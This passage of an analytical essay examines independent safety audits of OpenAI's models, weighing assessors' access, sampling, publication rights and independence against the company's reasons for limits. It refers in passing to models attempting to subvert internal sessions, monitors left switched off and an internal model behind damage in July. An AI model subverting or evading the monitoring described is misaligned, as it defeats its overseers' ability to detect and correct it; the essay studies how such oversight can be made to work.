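The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Chen referred to "initial" access, and OpenAI had always planned two stages, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later. Meinke, however, wrote about the full scope. Neither side has published the agreement, and talks were continuing as of December 5, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Apollo has an interest in a larger role, though it took some risk by criticising the company that controls its access.

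Von Arx's group, Nightingale, wrote in a memo that the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough to assess Apollo's four claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports the group's concern that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

If Meinke's description is accurate, this concern is well founded. Material from one part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether other parts did, and it would reveal almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff use models from day to day. METR's first assessment is also limited to a single training run, but METR is asking only about that run. Narrow access is acceptable when the claim is equally narrow, but it becomes a problem when a company can present a review of a small part as if it covered the whole.

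The number of records assessors read matters too. Suppose models attempt subversion in one of every 10,000 internal sessions, and assessors can recognise every attempt. If they read 5,000 sessions chosen at random, they have about a 61 percent chance of finding nothing (0.9999^5,000). With 50,000 sessions, the chance falls below 1 percent. These figures hold only if the sample is random. If OpenAI supplies sessions from one project and the attempts happened in another, reading more sessions from the first will not help.

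Brundage and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such reviews. Their AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Each higher level requires deeper access, and readers can put more confidence in the result.

On the terms OpenAI announced, Apollo's pilot would go well beyond a test of the finished model, but it still belongs towards the lower end of this scale because it lasts four months and uses material that OpenAI selects. On the terms Meinke describes, it might not be an audit of a whole system, which even the lowest level requires. Neither version comes close to AAL-4, because an assessor can hardly detect deception by a company that decides which records the assessor sees and which employees may speak freely.

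### Who decides what the public reads

A developer can also limit an audit after the work is finished by controlling the report. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2026, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought control over what their new assessors could publish. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators. OpenAI defended cuts to reports as a way to protect confidential information.

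The terms Apollo later published are better than a general right of approval. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Meinke's complaint shows one use of openness about limits, since the public learned of the problem in the first month of the pilot.

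A stricter rule bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it in conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the account, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report only the refusal and its effect on the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also makes Apollo rely on records to confirm what employees say, so any restriction on access to those records also limits what Apollo can publish about its interviews.

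Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential material. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. If it found that one of them behaved like the model behind most of the damage in July, the public report could not include the finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still see it, because the committee receives the complete report.

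OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less so for a finding that OpenAI left its monitors off, because that gives an attacker little help once the monitors are running. A fixed deadline would give the company time for repairs without letting it postpone bad news indefinitely.

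### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

If assessors depend on employees to point out problems, employees have to feel safe doing so. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, told Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, that the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

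This is one side of a dispute between OpenAI and its former employees, and it cannot by itself establish why OpenAI fired them. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking to assessors, especially when employees who are not on the approved list cannot have a substantive conversation with assessors without OpenAI knowing. A confidential channel would reduce this problem. Assessors could then look for records that confirm what they hear, without revealing their source.

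### The case for limits

OpenAI has good reasons for some of its restrictions. Its training methods are valuable to competitors, and assessors may work with several developers. Trading firms made a similar argument when the CFTC wanted to inspect their source code. But the need for secrecy is a stronger reason to restrict what assessors publish than what they see. Bank examiners routinely read confidential records without publishing them, and OpenAI could let assessors read its training records on the same condition.

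Security is a better reason to restrict access itself. Anyone who can copy an unreleased model could leak it or have it stolen. EconoTimes also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems are highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. OpenAI gives Transluce's staff OpenAI devices and workspace, and may screen the staff for security risks. These precautions let assessors see sensitive material without taking it away, so they are not a reason to show assessors only part of what they need.

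Assessors are also scarce. Apollo is sending six people to study a company whose agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a single incident. Even with unlimited access, six people could read only a small fraction of OpenAI's records, so they need to choose a few important questions. This is a good reason for a limited pilot, provided that the assessors choose the questions. METR's agreement comes closest to this, because METR decides what to look for within the run it is studying.

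OpenAI's staff know its systems far better than any visitor. They can examine every training run and return to a problem the following week, whereas Transluce will leave after six weeks. An internal team should therefore do most of the checking. But even with that knowledge, OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June after tracing a security alert to it. An outsider adds the most by asking what the internal team did with its warnings, which requires access to the team's records and freedom to talk to its members.

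OpenAI could also reply to its critics that it was not obliged to offer anything. If assessors demand too much from a voluntary programme, a developer may cancel it or choose assessors who ask for less. That risk is a practical reason to accept a modest first pilot, but it is also a serious weakness of voluntary audits. British supervisors, by contrast, can demand a trading firm's records without first negotiating which ones they may read.

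### What makes an audit worth having

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. The disputes since then suggest five conditions.

1. **Access.** Assessors should be able to choose their own samples and to see a list of everything they have not examined. Transluce may ask for more access as it goes, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
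2. **Independence.** Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and workspace costs. But OpenAI approves its staff and must agree the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which is good evidence that it values its independence, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
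3. **A standard.** Transluce will use a published standard, AEF-1, to document the conditions it worked under. Somebody also has to decide how well a model must behave to pass. Apollo's four claims are a good start because evidence could prove them false.
4. **Freedom to publish.** Assessors need to be able to publish an unfavourable conclusion even when they must withhold some of the evidence, and to state that they withheld it.
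5. **Someone who must act.** OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can also take disputes over access to it. The published terms do not oblige the committee to order repairs, whereas Knight Capital's consultant could insist on them.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how badly an audit can fail even when the auditor has a detailed standard and a legal right to see the books. Wirecard paid the accounting firm EY to audit its accounts, and EY approved them for about a decade. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency within days. Germany's audit supervisor, APAS, concluded in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. The public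 authorities had not done much better. In 2019, while journalists were reporting evidence of fraud, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares.
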